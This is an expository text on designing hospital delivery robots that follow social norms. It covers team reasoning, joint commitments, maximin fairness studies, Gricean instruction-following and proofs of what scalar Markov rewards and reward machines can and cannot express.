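The two robots met head-on at the wall opposite the lift. Each had maximised the fleet's expected utility given its estimate of the other, but the fleet got a utility of 0 when it could have had 2.

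Team reasoning avoids this. Each robot lists the combinations of actions, finds the best one for the group, and does its own part in it. Both robots find that keeping left together is best, so both keep left. In the economist Michael Bacharach's version, which Hakli quotes, this conclusion needs four premises. The first is that the agent belongs to a group. The other three are that it is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, that every member wants the group's utility to be as high as possible, and that one combination of actions is the unique best. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

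A can predict from these premises that B will keep left only by assuming that B reasons as a member of the team, because the premises don't include which side B will take. So team reasoning isn't superfluous, even if A already knows this much about B and could simply respond to the prediction.

The premises are easy to satisfy in a fleet that runs the same software, but harder when A meets a visitor pushing a trolley. If the visitor is likely to keep right, A should keep right too, even if another combination would be better for them both. Team reasoning also gives no answer when two combinations tie for best. People often settle ties by converging on whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. An arrow painted on the floor would be simpler than programming focal points into a robot, which Hakli thinks is difficult because they depend so much on context.

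### Reasoning as "I" and reasoning as "we"

According to Bacharach, an agent that identifies with a group changes in two ways. In a preference transformation, it replaces its private preferences with the group's. In an agency transformation, it asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" The robots by the lift had made the first change but not the second, which is why they got stuck even though they had the same preferences.

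Hakli connects this to the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's distinction between the I-mode and the we-mode. People acting in the I-mode reason from their own attitudes and are committed only to themselves. In the we-mode, they reason from the group's attitudes, treat the group as an agent that can choose between joint actions, and carry out their parts of the action it chooses. They are also collectively committed to what the group is doing.

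In I-mode planning, each robot in a fleet makes its own plan and then adjusts it where it conflicts with the others' plans. The Singapore software described earlier works roughly like this, since each fleet proposes itineraries before the judge picks a combination. In we-mode planning, the robots first look for the best plan for the whole group, and then each works out its own part. They still have to monitor one another, because a lift may fail or a battery may run down partway through.

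A robot cannot dictate everyone's part when the group includes people. Suppose robot C and a nurse are clearing used linen from a ward. C might work out that it would be quickest for the nurse to strip the beds while C holds the bags at the door. C can go to the door and revise the plan if the nurse starts carrying linen out instead. Hakli argues that robots that reason explicitly about intentions will need to represent group intentions as well as individual ones, both to act as group members and to understand people who are doing so. This doesn't mean building an extra agent to stand for the group.

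Some philosophers doubt that group intentions are necessary. Kirk Ludwig argues that individual intentions are enough. If you and I both intend to maximise the group's utility, and keeping left together is the only way to do that, then I keep left. Hakli replies that agents intend to reach goals, such as getting past each other, rather than to maximise utility functions, and that being rational means choosing the better way of reaching those goals. Keeping left together and keeping right together both achieve the goal. Neither robot can choose between these joint outcomes alone, so Hakli concludes that the "we" has to choose. On this view, Ludwig's argument covers only the special case in which there is just one way to reach the goal.

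This dispute matters less to a programmer than it might seem, because on either view the software has to rank joint actions and pick out the robot's own part. Hakli says that the way people coordinate fits the predictions of team reasoning, but that nobody knows whether any explicit reasoning produces it.

### Leaving a shared task

Suppose A has agreed to collect B's specimens on its way back from the wards, so that B can go and charge. Halfway there, another ward offers A a job. Finishing the collection is worth 6 to A and the new job is worth 8. If A recalculates at every step and takes the best option, it abandons B's specimens.

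People expect more of each other when they act together. In *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions*, a symposium on joint action at the 2020 Collective Intentionality Conference, the organisers noted that people may stay in a joint activity even when more attractive options come up. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains this by what partners owe one another. In *Walking Together*, she describes Jack and Sue out on a walk. If Jack draws ahead without noticing, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* adds a case in which José is walking to the bank with Marta and suddenly stops. Marta may demand an explanation, and even that he start walking again.

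Gilbert (2022) traces these entitlements to a joint commitment, which the parties make together and none can cancel alone. Each has obligations to the others, and anyone who wants to leave early needs the others to agree. On Gilbert's view, as Bratman (2008) describes it, these obligations are not essentially moral, so two thieves who plan a burglary together could be obligated to each other to do their parts.

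A robot could keep a record of each joint commitment, listing its partners, its own part and the conditions that end the commitment: the task is finished, it has become impossible, or the partners have released the robot. While the record is open, A treats the new job's value of 8 only as a reason to ask B for release, and does not weigh the job against the collection. B may agree, perhaps because it has found enough charge to fetch the specimens itself.

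If A faces only a penalty for switching tasks, it will switch when an offer is good enough to outweigh the penalty. Under a joint commitment, whether A stays depends on B's answer. B therefore has what earlier examples called an institutional power, since it can change what A is obliged to do. A "code blue" can still override the commitment, but A then owes B an explanation.

Not everyone thinks such obligations are essential to acting together. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, by the philosopher Michael Bratman, argues that people can act together by using the capacity that lets each of them plan their own activities over time, along with further elements such as plans that fit together and partners who respond to what the others do. On this view, partners often have obligations to each other too, but their planning explains how they act together.

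Gilbert relies on readers sharing the intuition that Marta may rebuke José. *Intuitions about joint commitment* reports how people with no background in the subject responded to controlled scenarios. Their responses hinted at a link between commitment and joint action, but gave no evidence that people regard commitment as essential to it. The paper concludes that intuitions alone may be a poor basis for a theory. The hospital's staff can still require robots to get release before leaving a shared task, whether or not this is part of the meaning of "together".

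### Can a robot owe anyone anything?

At the Collective Intentionality Conference, Hakli argued that robots cannot, strictly speaking, have obligations or make social commitments, because they are not autonomous in the sense that would make it fitting to hold them responsible. Engineers can still program them to behave exactly as a committed partner would, and people may treat them as partners for practical purposes.

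Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, takes the opposite view. Much of what people say about rights and duties in shared activities helps them cooperate. They criticise a partner to show what they expect, praise them as encouragement, and apologise to signal that they are ready to continue. Löhr argues that if this language serves the same purposes with a robot, people are using it correctly, and the robot has the duties and entitlements it implies, even if the robot is not conscious. In one example, Arnold loses interest in a hike with Anita, a robot, and walks off without telling her. If Anita is a simple machine, Arnold owes her nothing, though he may owe an explanation to the company that lent her. If she can judge whether criticism is justified, respond to it, state her own conditions for cooperating and refuse to go on when people break them, then Arnold has failed to give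 her the notice she was entitled to.

By this standard, the three delivery robots are simple machines. A nurse who abandons a joint task with C may have let the hospital down, but not C. It matters more who is answerable when a robot fails a nurse. Löhr suggests that if a robot oversalts the soup, people should correct the robot, since the company would say only that its algorithm still has to learn. That may be enough for soup, but a nurse who has been waiting for blood needs somebody at the hospital to answer for the delay.

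Feeling committed to a robot can affect how people work with it, even if Hakli is right. John Michael, another speaker at the symposium, suggested that people who feel this commitment may be more patient when the robot works badly, stay vigilant when it works so smoothly that the task becomes boring, and make more effort to teach it.

### Serving the worst-off person first

A single action often affects several people at once. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, studied this with a hotel manager who can serve only one drink to two guests. In one of their examples, the guests' enjoyment of the four drinks comes to this:

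| Drink | Guest who likes it less | Guest who likes it more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

A manager who wants the highest total serves drink 3. One who follows maximin, the principle of making the worst-off party as well off as possible, serves drink 2, because the less happy guest then gets 5. A manager who wants the guests to be as equal as possible serves drink 1, and one who wants to make somebody as happy as possible serves drink 4.

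In the first experiment, online participants in the United States each saw 20 such tables. Gates and colleagues estimated which of the four rules best described each person's choices. Maximin fitted best for 83 percent of the 36 people who played the manager. When participants said what a robot manager should serve, the figure was 63 percent. It was 83 percent when the robot's guests were friends and 71 percent when they were strangers. These differences were not statistically significant. For the group who played the manager, a model fitted to half the people and half the tables predicted 73 percent of the remaining choices, against 25 percent by chance.

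Other participants imagined being one of the two guests without knowing which. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, proposed choosing principles for a society from behind a similar "veil of ignorance". Unlike maximin, expected-utility theory recommends the drink with the highest total, because someone with an even chance of being either guest expects 7.5 from drink 3 and 6.5 from drink 2. The economist John Harsanyi defended roughly this position against Rawls. Maximin fitted best for 48 percent of the participants, and some of their explanations sounded more like gambling than fairness.

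In further experiments, the manager served two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Maximin described the choices best when Gates and colleagues applied it to each guest's total over all the rounds. People let a guest do badly in one round if later rounds made up for it. A delivery robot that followed their example would need to record which people it had already kept waiting.

These results give the worst-off norm only limited support. Participants saw everyone's enjoyment as exact, non-negative numbers. Nobody in the story was in greater need than anyone else, whereas in a hospital, need is the main reason for putting one patient ahead of another.

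Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built maximin into software agents called RAWL·E. Four agents move around a grid gathering berries. They lose health at every step, regain some by eating, and die if it reaches zero. They can also throw berries to one another. In one version of the grid, tall agents can harvest only from trees and short agents only from the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries.

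Each agent learns by Q-learning, with a neural network estimating the values. After each action, an "ethics module" compares the lowest well-being of any agent before and after. Well-being is how long an agent could survive on its health and its berries. If the minimum has gone up, the agent that acted gets an extra reward of 0.4. If it could have raised the minimum but did something else, it loses 0.4. The baseline agents learn the same way without the module. Both kinds get 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, but RAWL·E agents get 0.8 for finding or eating one, against 1.0 for the baseline, so that the module does not simply give them more reward overall.

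Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. The averages for the allotments were:

| Measure | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent who ate fewest | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
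| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in the lowest and total numbers of berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the difference in survival was tiny. The gains in well-being were much clearer. RAWL·E agents also developed more sharing habits, such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was not. Woodgate and colleagues call a behaviour a norm once 90 percent of agents adopt it. It would be only a regularity by the definition used here, because the agents don't demand it of each other.

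Fairness did not reduce the total in this simulation, but the table of drinks shows that it can. The module also measures fairness crudely. If two agents are equally badly off, helping one doesn't raise the minimum, so the helper gets no bonus. A robot trained this way would get no bonus for reaching the first of two equally sick patients. In general, no scalar Markov reward (a single number for each state and action, regardless of history) can express maximin, so the extra reward can only push agents towards it.

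### Understanding what a partner means

People who work together also follow norms about how they talk. The philosopher Paul Grice grouped these under four maxims: give enough information but not too much (quantity), say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). A nurse who says "take this to ward 5" when two parcels are on the counter breaks the maxim of manner. A cooperative porter works out which parcel the nurse means, or asks.

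Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, tested whether these maxims help an AI agent deal with such instructions. A person and an agent share a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems. The person wants a particular gem and gives the agent instructions in ordinary English. The agent runs on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In one version, its prompt tells it to check each instruction against the maxims and, if the instruction breaks one, to apply a further "inference norm":

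- If the instruction leaves something out, the agent fills the gap from the layout of the grid and the person's likely goal.
- If it is impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous, the agent asks for clarification and offers options.

The other version has the same information about the task, and the same advice on considering context and the person's intentions, but no maxims.

Saad and colleagues gave both versions 55 instructions on 25 grids. Twenty of the instructions were clear and the rest were faulty. With the norms, the agent got 95.27 percent of the actions right, against 74.73 percent without them. Its answers averaged 228 characters with the norms and 401 without. In one case, the person asked for "the red keys" on a grid with three red keys, where two red doors blocked the way to a gem. The agent with norms fetched two keys, and the one without fetched one.

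The agent with norms classified 52 of the 55 instructions correctly. In the other three cases, it mistook a clear instruction for an incomplete one. This mistake would be tiresome if a porter made it too often, but it is probably safer than mistaking an incomplete instruction for a clear one.

The result calls for caution, partly because the paper's first author rated the answers. With the norms prompt, the model also had to explain what was wrong with each instruction before answering, and the worked examples included such explanations, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from Grice's norms. Much stronger models are now available and may benefit less from having the norms in the prompt.

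Expected utility can account for much of this behaviour. Suppose delivering the right parcel has a utility of 0, delivering the wrong one has a utility of −10, and interrupting the nurse to ask subtracts 1. If the two parcels are equally likely, guessing has an expected utility of −5, so the robot should ask. If it is 95 percent sure, guessing has an expected utility of −0.5, so it should go ahead. The robot can use the maxims to decide what to look for and this calculation to decide when a doubt is worth raising.

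### Is each demand only a different utility function?

A defender of expected utility can try to treat the other demands the same way. On this view, a robot that does its part for the group maximises the group's utility, one that serves the worst-off patient has a utility function that gives weight to fairness, and one that keeps its commitments assigns low utility to breaking them.

The reply works well for unclear instructions, because the nurse and the robot want the same thing and the robot lacks only information. But it leaves out honesty. If a delivery is twenty minutes away and a patient would be calmer believing it was two, a robot that cares only about the patient's comfort has a reason to tell the patient two minutes. The maxim of quality forbids this, and a designer would have to add the value of truthfulness to the utility function separately. Löhr also counts staying on topic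 in a conversation among the things partners owe each other, which makes it more than an efficient way to exchange information.

The reply also works for maximin in a single choice. One can score each drink by the lower of its two numbers and choose the drink with the highest expected score without breaking any of the axioms. But this scoring can miss whether a procedure is fair. Suppose a robot can reach only one of two equally sick patients in time, and the patient it reaches gets 10 while the other gets 0. The score is 0 whichever patient it chooses, so tossing a coin also has an expected score of 0. Yet a coin toss seems fairer than always choosing the patient with the lower room number, since it gives each patient an expected 5. A defender can distinguish "missed out after a fair draw" from "missed out because of a room number", but then fairness enters through the description of the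 outcomes, as the last-dock norm did.

In the team reasoning example, the robots by the lift already had the group's utility function but still failed, because the group as a whole needed to maximise it. Team reasoning is compatible with expected-utility theory in the sense that the result can be described as maximisation with the fleet as the agent. But the theory takes the agent as given, while team reasoning is about which agent should maximise. Joint commitment fits the theory least well. A designer can write a utility function that penalises leaving as heavily as they like, and even one that removes the penalty if B consents, but they must first have decided that B's consent is what counts.

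All the group versions also need a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Each person's scale is arbitrary, as the dock example showed, so multiplying all of one guest's numbers by four doesn't change the preferences they represent. Suppose the same guest is less keen on both drink 2 and drink 3, and we multiply that guest's numbers by four. Drink 2 then gives the guests 20 and 8, and drink 3 gives them 16 and 11. Of these two drinks, drink 2 now has the higher total and drink 3 is the maximin choice, the reverse of the original result. The guests' preferences don't determine which scale is right, so somebody has to judge how much a point for one person is worth against a point for another.

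People can then ask why they should accept that judgement. The question hardly arises for three robots with one owner, because the hospital can give them all the same function and they have no interests of their own that could conflict with it. But if the robots belong to different companies, their owners may not agree on whose deliveries count for most. Partners in a joint commitment have agreed to it, whereas a patient waiting for medicine has usually agreed to nothing, and may think that the robots should go first to whoever has waited longest. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, warns that designing AI around one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reasonably reject it, and has experimented with agents that combine several principles. The difficulty remains, because someone still has to choose the principles and how much each of them counts.

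## Why a reward signal cannot carry most norms

A robot that learns by trial and error learns to do whatever earns the most reward, so engineers usually turn a norm into a penalty, a fixed amount subtracted from the reward for each violation. This is harder than describing outcomes finely enough for a utility function, because an outcome can include a whole history, with every promise in it, while a scalar Markov reward is a single number that does not depend on earlier events. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Later proofs show that this is false for many norms if the signal is a Markov reward.

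### The price of entering an isolation ward

Suppose the hospital forbids delivery robots to enter an isolation ward and sets the penalty for entering at 50. Robot A has a delivery worth 60 that it can make only by going through the ward. A weighs the penalty against the value of the delivery, and since going through yields 60 − 50 = 10 and refusing the job yields 0, it enters the ward despite the ban.

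The hospital then raises the penalty to one million. A stops taking the short cut, but because its navigation is imperfect, it still has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of straying into the ward on each trip. The expected penalty is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 per trip. An ordinary delivery is worth 10, so each trip has an expected value of −90 and A stays in its dock.

Any penalty between 60 and 100,000 avoids both failures. At 1,000, the short cut yields −940 and the expected penalty for straying is only 0.1 per trip. But the range depends on what deliveries are worth and how well the robot steers. If a delivery worth 2,000 comes up, A will take the short cut despite the 1,000 penalty. If a worn wheel raises the chance of straying to one in fifty, the expected penalty rises to 20 per trip and A gives up ordinary deliveries. When both happen at once, no penalty works, because it would have to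 be above 2,000 to deter the short cut and below 500 to keep A making ordinary deliveries.

The penalty has to deter deliberate entry and also determine how much A will give up to avoid accidents. A prohibition on choosing to enter rules out deliberate entry whatever the delivery is worth, and a separate standard of care covers accidents. A designer can imitate this with two penalties, a huge one for the command to enter and a moderate one for straying. But A might then choose a route on which it is likely to stray. A 50 percent chance of a penalty of 1,000 lowers the expected reward by 500, so a delivery worth 2,000 would still make the route worthwhile.

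Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue similarly against fixed penalties in deep learning. In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty that achieved this took seven full training runs, whereas a method that works with the requirement directly can do it in one. They also point out that lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a stated limit has been raised. They accept penalties for soft preferences, and warn that a system that meets a limit in training may still exceed it on new data.

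Some limits are out of reach of any fixed penalty, even when nothing changes. Suppose the hospital lets its robots use the passage beside the isolation ward for at most five minutes a day. The fleet has three possible plans, and the last three columns give the number of deliveries minus a penalty for each minute in the passage:

| Plan | Minutes | Deliveries | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
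| Avoid the passage | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ration it | 5 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| Use it freely | 10 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Rationing is the best plan within the limit, but no penalty gives it the highest score, because it beats avoiding the passage only if the penalty is below 2 and beats free use only if the penalty is above 4. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing happens when minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. A penalty coefficient below 1 gives the answer that ignores the limit, and one above 1 pushes sin x to 0.

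If the limit applies to the average over many days, the fleet can do even better by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to avoid the passage or use it freely. This averages five minutes and 55 deliveries. At a penalty of 3, the coin toss scores 40, the same as both plans it mixes, and no penalty makes it the only best choice. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the general point that a goal with a limit may have no best policy except a randomised one, whereas every scalar reward has a best policy that is not random.

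### Keeping to one side of the corridor

Penalties are only one way of choosing rewards, and a cleverer choice might seem to solve the problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learner by any choice of Markov reward at all. They considered three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable.
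- An ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A reward expresses a task if its expected totals from the starting state match the designer's classification or ordering. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

Their smallest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. A similar case can arise in the hospital corridor. Suppose a fire door halfway along is so narrow that every robot passes through the middle of it, whichever side it came from. A robot may keep left or right all the way but must not change sides, because that confuses people walking towards it. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right before the door, and l₂ and r₂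 the rewards after it, with any discount already included.

1. Left all the way must beat starting left and switching, so l₁ + l₂ > l₁ + r₂. Therefore l₂ > r₂.
2. Right all the way must beat starting right and switching, so r₁ + r₂ > r₁ + l₂. Therefore r₂ > l₂.

No reward values satisfy both conditions. The state after the door doesn't include which side the robot used before it, so the reward in that state can't depend on the earlier side. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the task is always to move in the same direction.

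They also supply an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, discounting later visits. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. A reward under which the acceptable policies beat the fringe also makes them beat all other unacceptable policies.
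3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value and to beat every fringe policy by at least a margin ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, to find the rewards with the largest ε. If ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise, no reward does.

In the corridor, step 3 gives l₂ − r₂ ≥ ε and r₂ − l₂ ≥ ε. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

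The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of its input, but that input includes a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Even an environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so the list could be very long.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore also arises outside contrived cases. However, nobody would want most of these random sets as norms, so the experiment can't show how many real norms lack a suitable reward.

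### Only weighted sums survive

Many norms compare several concerns, such as safety and speed or the needs of different patients. Suppose each concern has its own reward function, and some rule ranks policies by their expected total reward for each concern. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ, with fixed weights. The result extends Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining individuals' utilities into a group utility function.

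Four common kinds of rule fail this test except in special cases:

| Rule | Hospital version | When a scalar reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Keep out of the isolation ward as far as possible, and let deliveries break ties | The lower concerns rank policies exactly as the top one does, or exactly in reverse, or not at all |
| Maximin | Judge a policy by the ward it serves worst | One ward is worst served under every policy |
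| Threshold-counting | Count the wards that get at least 20 deliveries a day | Every policy meets the same thresholds |
| Constrained | Reach a set level of safety, then maximise deliveries | All policies reach the level, or none can exceed it, or safety and deliveries rank policies identically |

A simple example proves that a scalar reward can't always express maximin. Robot C has one warm meal left, worth 10 to whichever of wards 3 and 5 gets it. As with the two equally sick patients, a coin toss gives each ward an expected 5, while a fixed choice leaves one ward with 0. Maximin applied to these expectations therefore ranks the coin toss above both fixed choices. Now let x and y be the scalar rewards for going to ward 3 and ward 5. The coin toss has an expected reward of (x + y)/2, which can't be higher than both x and y, so no scalar reward gives the same ranking.

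This version of maximin uses what each ward can expect before the toss. The earlier rule, which scored drinks by their lower number, used what people ended up with, so it was compatible with expected utility.

Over a series of meals, C could be fair without a coin by alternating between the wards, but it would need a record of which ward it served last. Skalse and Abate give this as the intuition behind their result. The best choice under maximin can depend on what each party has already received, but a Markov reward always has a best policy that ignores the past.

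They prove a related result about risk. Someone might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Expected-utility theory can represent this caution with a second utility function in which large totals count for less. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can make that adjustment for all trajectories. A hospital that prefers steady delivery times to a faster average with occasional long waits may face the same obstacle.

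### Rewards with more than one number

One response is to use more than one number for the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. This preference breaks the continuity axiom, as absolute prohibitions do in general. They prove that a two-part reward represents the agent's preferences if the other three axioms hold, continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and past events don't affect preferences about the future. The first part tracks the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second tracks ordinary utility, and the agent compares it only when two options tie on the first.

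With two-part rewards, as with ordinary ones, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state under mild conditions. Problems with limits, such as five minutes in the passage, can lack such a policy. But a two-part reward would keep robot A in its dock if every trip carried some risk of straying into the ward. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only concerns that nobody would trade off, which may be less common in practice.

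They also accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose any two of A's available policies either have equal risk or differ in risk by at least one in ten thousand, and the deliveries at stake never total more than 100. Any penalty above one million then always gives safety priority. The penalty stops working if the hospital opens a new route that is riskier by only one in a hundred thousand, because the extra risk may then reduce the reward by little more than 10, which additional deliveries could outweigh.

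### Always being able to get back

Some norms are about what a robot could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks "modal", the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A hospital might similarly require every robot to be able to reach a dock at all times, and a robot could comply without ever going near one.

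In any single environment that the designers fully understand, an ordinary reward is enough, because they can work out every state from which the robot couldn't reach a dock and penalise entering it. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the modal condition makes no difference to how policies rank. Suppose C can leave the east wing only through a fire door, and builders lock it. If the state description doesn't include the door, C gets the same reward for entering the wing as before, even though it can no longer get out.

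Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with tasks that aren't modal. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A manufacturer that ships the same robot to two hospitals may therefore need a different reward for each.

Modal norms are useful because designers make mistakes about the environment. If a simulation underestimates how often robots skid, a robot trained to stay out of unsafe places may drive up to the edge of one. A robot that avoids places from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one has a margin for error. Skalse and Abate sketch a way to train such a robot. Alongside its main task, it would learn how well it could get back to a dock from each state, and its reward would depend on that estimate. They leave building and testing the method to future work.

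### Where the theorems stop

Rewards can still produce any particular policy that picks one fixed action in each state. The designer gives 0 for that action and −1 for every other action, which makes the chosen policy the best one. The problem at the fire door arose only because the hospital wanted to leave both sides open, so it disappears if the hospital decides that robots keep left.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set under some reward. These are the sets formed by listing the permitted actions in each state and letting the agent choose freely among them. Many everyday norms have this form. "Do not enter the isolation ward" forbids certain actions in certain states, so a reward can express it perfectly as long as the robot has nothing else to do. Once the designer adds a reward for deliveries, that reward can again outweigh the penalty for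 entering the ward.

The theorem about weighted sums requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to pick out the best. Skalse and Abate require this because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones it might settle on. Under the 0 and −1 scheme without discounting, a robot that once stops in front of a resuscitation team loses 1, while a robot that twice takes a slightly slow turning loses 2, so the scheme ranks the first robot higher. The scheme also requires the designer to know the right action in every state beforehand. The ranking of bad policies matters much less for a simple task that a robot can learn almost perfectly.

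In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues identified the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent preferences between policies, a result that Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest form, with a constant discount factor γ, the fifth condition says that for any event e and any two futures f and g,

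u(e, then f) − u(e, then g) = γ[u(f) − u(g)]

An event can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order, because γ is never negative. Promises, however, do reverse the order of futures. Let e be C's promise to leave the near dock free for A, f a future in which C leaves it free, and g one in which C takes it. Without the promise, C prefers g, so the right-hand side is negative. After the promise, the norm requires C to prefer f, so the left-hand side is positive.

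### Adding memory

A robot can handle promises if its state includes a record of them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic way to add such records. A reward machine has a finite number of memory states and moves between them when certain events happen. Its current state determines which rewards apply. In the paper's main example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching an office only if it has already picked up coffee and hasn't broken any decorations on the way.

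C's promise needs two memory states, "no promise" and "promised". The machine enters "promised" when C sends A the message and leaves it when A gets back from the laboratory. Taking the near dock is penalised only in the "promised" state. The corridor norm is just as easy to encode, because the machine only has to store which side the robot used before the fire door and subtract 1 if the robot then changes sides.

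The robot now chooses its actions based on both the physical state and the memory state, and the reward is Markov again over these pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov. However, the number of pairs is the number of physical states multiplied by the number of memory states. With 10,000 physical states, one promise makes 20,000 pairs, and ten independent promises make 10,000 × 2¹⁰, or about 10 million. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce how much experience the robot needs by letting the learning algorithm use the machine's structure, for example to work out what reward a step would have earned in a different memory state.

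A reward machine cannot count without limit, because its memory is finite. It can enforce "no more than three visits" with one memory state for each count from zero to three and another for "too many". Fairness over time requires many more states. If each of 20 patients' waiting times could fall into any of ten bands, a machine would need 10²⁰ memory states to track them all. Engineers would have to summarise the waiting times, and the summary might leave out something the norm depends on.

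A standard reward machine also relies on an explicit labelling function that detects when each high-level event occurs, as *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes. A machine for the corridor norm would need a label for "blocking", so someone would still have to decide what counts as blocking. Standard machines also output fixed numbers, so they can't represent a reward that varies randomly. The 2025 work on stochastic reward machines extends them to cover this case.

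Memory doesn't solve every problem. The proof about the warm meal involves a single choice with no history, so a record of the past can't help. Even with a penalty that depends on memory, C will break its promise if the reward for a delivery is large enough.

Abel and Ho list several ways of specifying goals that can express more than Markov rewards, including constrained goals, lexicographic goals and temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences of states). But they point out that Markov rewards suit the standard algorithms for planning and learning, which is a good reason to use them when they are adequate.

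No alternative is best for everything. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than temporal logic, because they can't express requirements on an infinite sequence. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) found that each formalism can express tasks that the other can't. The papers differ because a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a sequence, whereas a reward machine can also give partial credit, and Subramani and colleagues compare the resulting rankings of policies.

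"On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning" compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and concludes that none can both express everything the others can and be optimised straightforwardly with current techniques. One of the more expressive options gives the agent many reward functions and combines each policy's expected totals into a single score, using any function the designer chooses. It can represent maximin and limits, but not strict priorities in general, because no single score can reproduce every lexicographic ranking. Its full expressive power requires a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or four million for a robot with 1,000 states and four actions.

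## Writing norms in a form a robot can check

Before a norm can be used in a reward, a limit or a separate check, someone has to write it in a form that a program can test. A new porter would understand "Give way to patients in the corridor unless you are carrying urgent blood" without further explanation, but for a program someone also has to specify who counts as a patient, what giving way consists of, how soon it has to happen, and what "unless" allows.

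### One rule in three notations

Scheutz and Arnold's schema, from *Feats without Heroes*, has a context C on the left of an arrow. On the right is an obligation (O) or a permission (P), or the absence of one (¬), for an action α or a state σ:

C → {¬}{O, P}{α, σ}

The corridor rule takes two lines:

- patient approaching, no urgent blood → O(give way)
- patient approaching, urgent blood → ¬O(give way)

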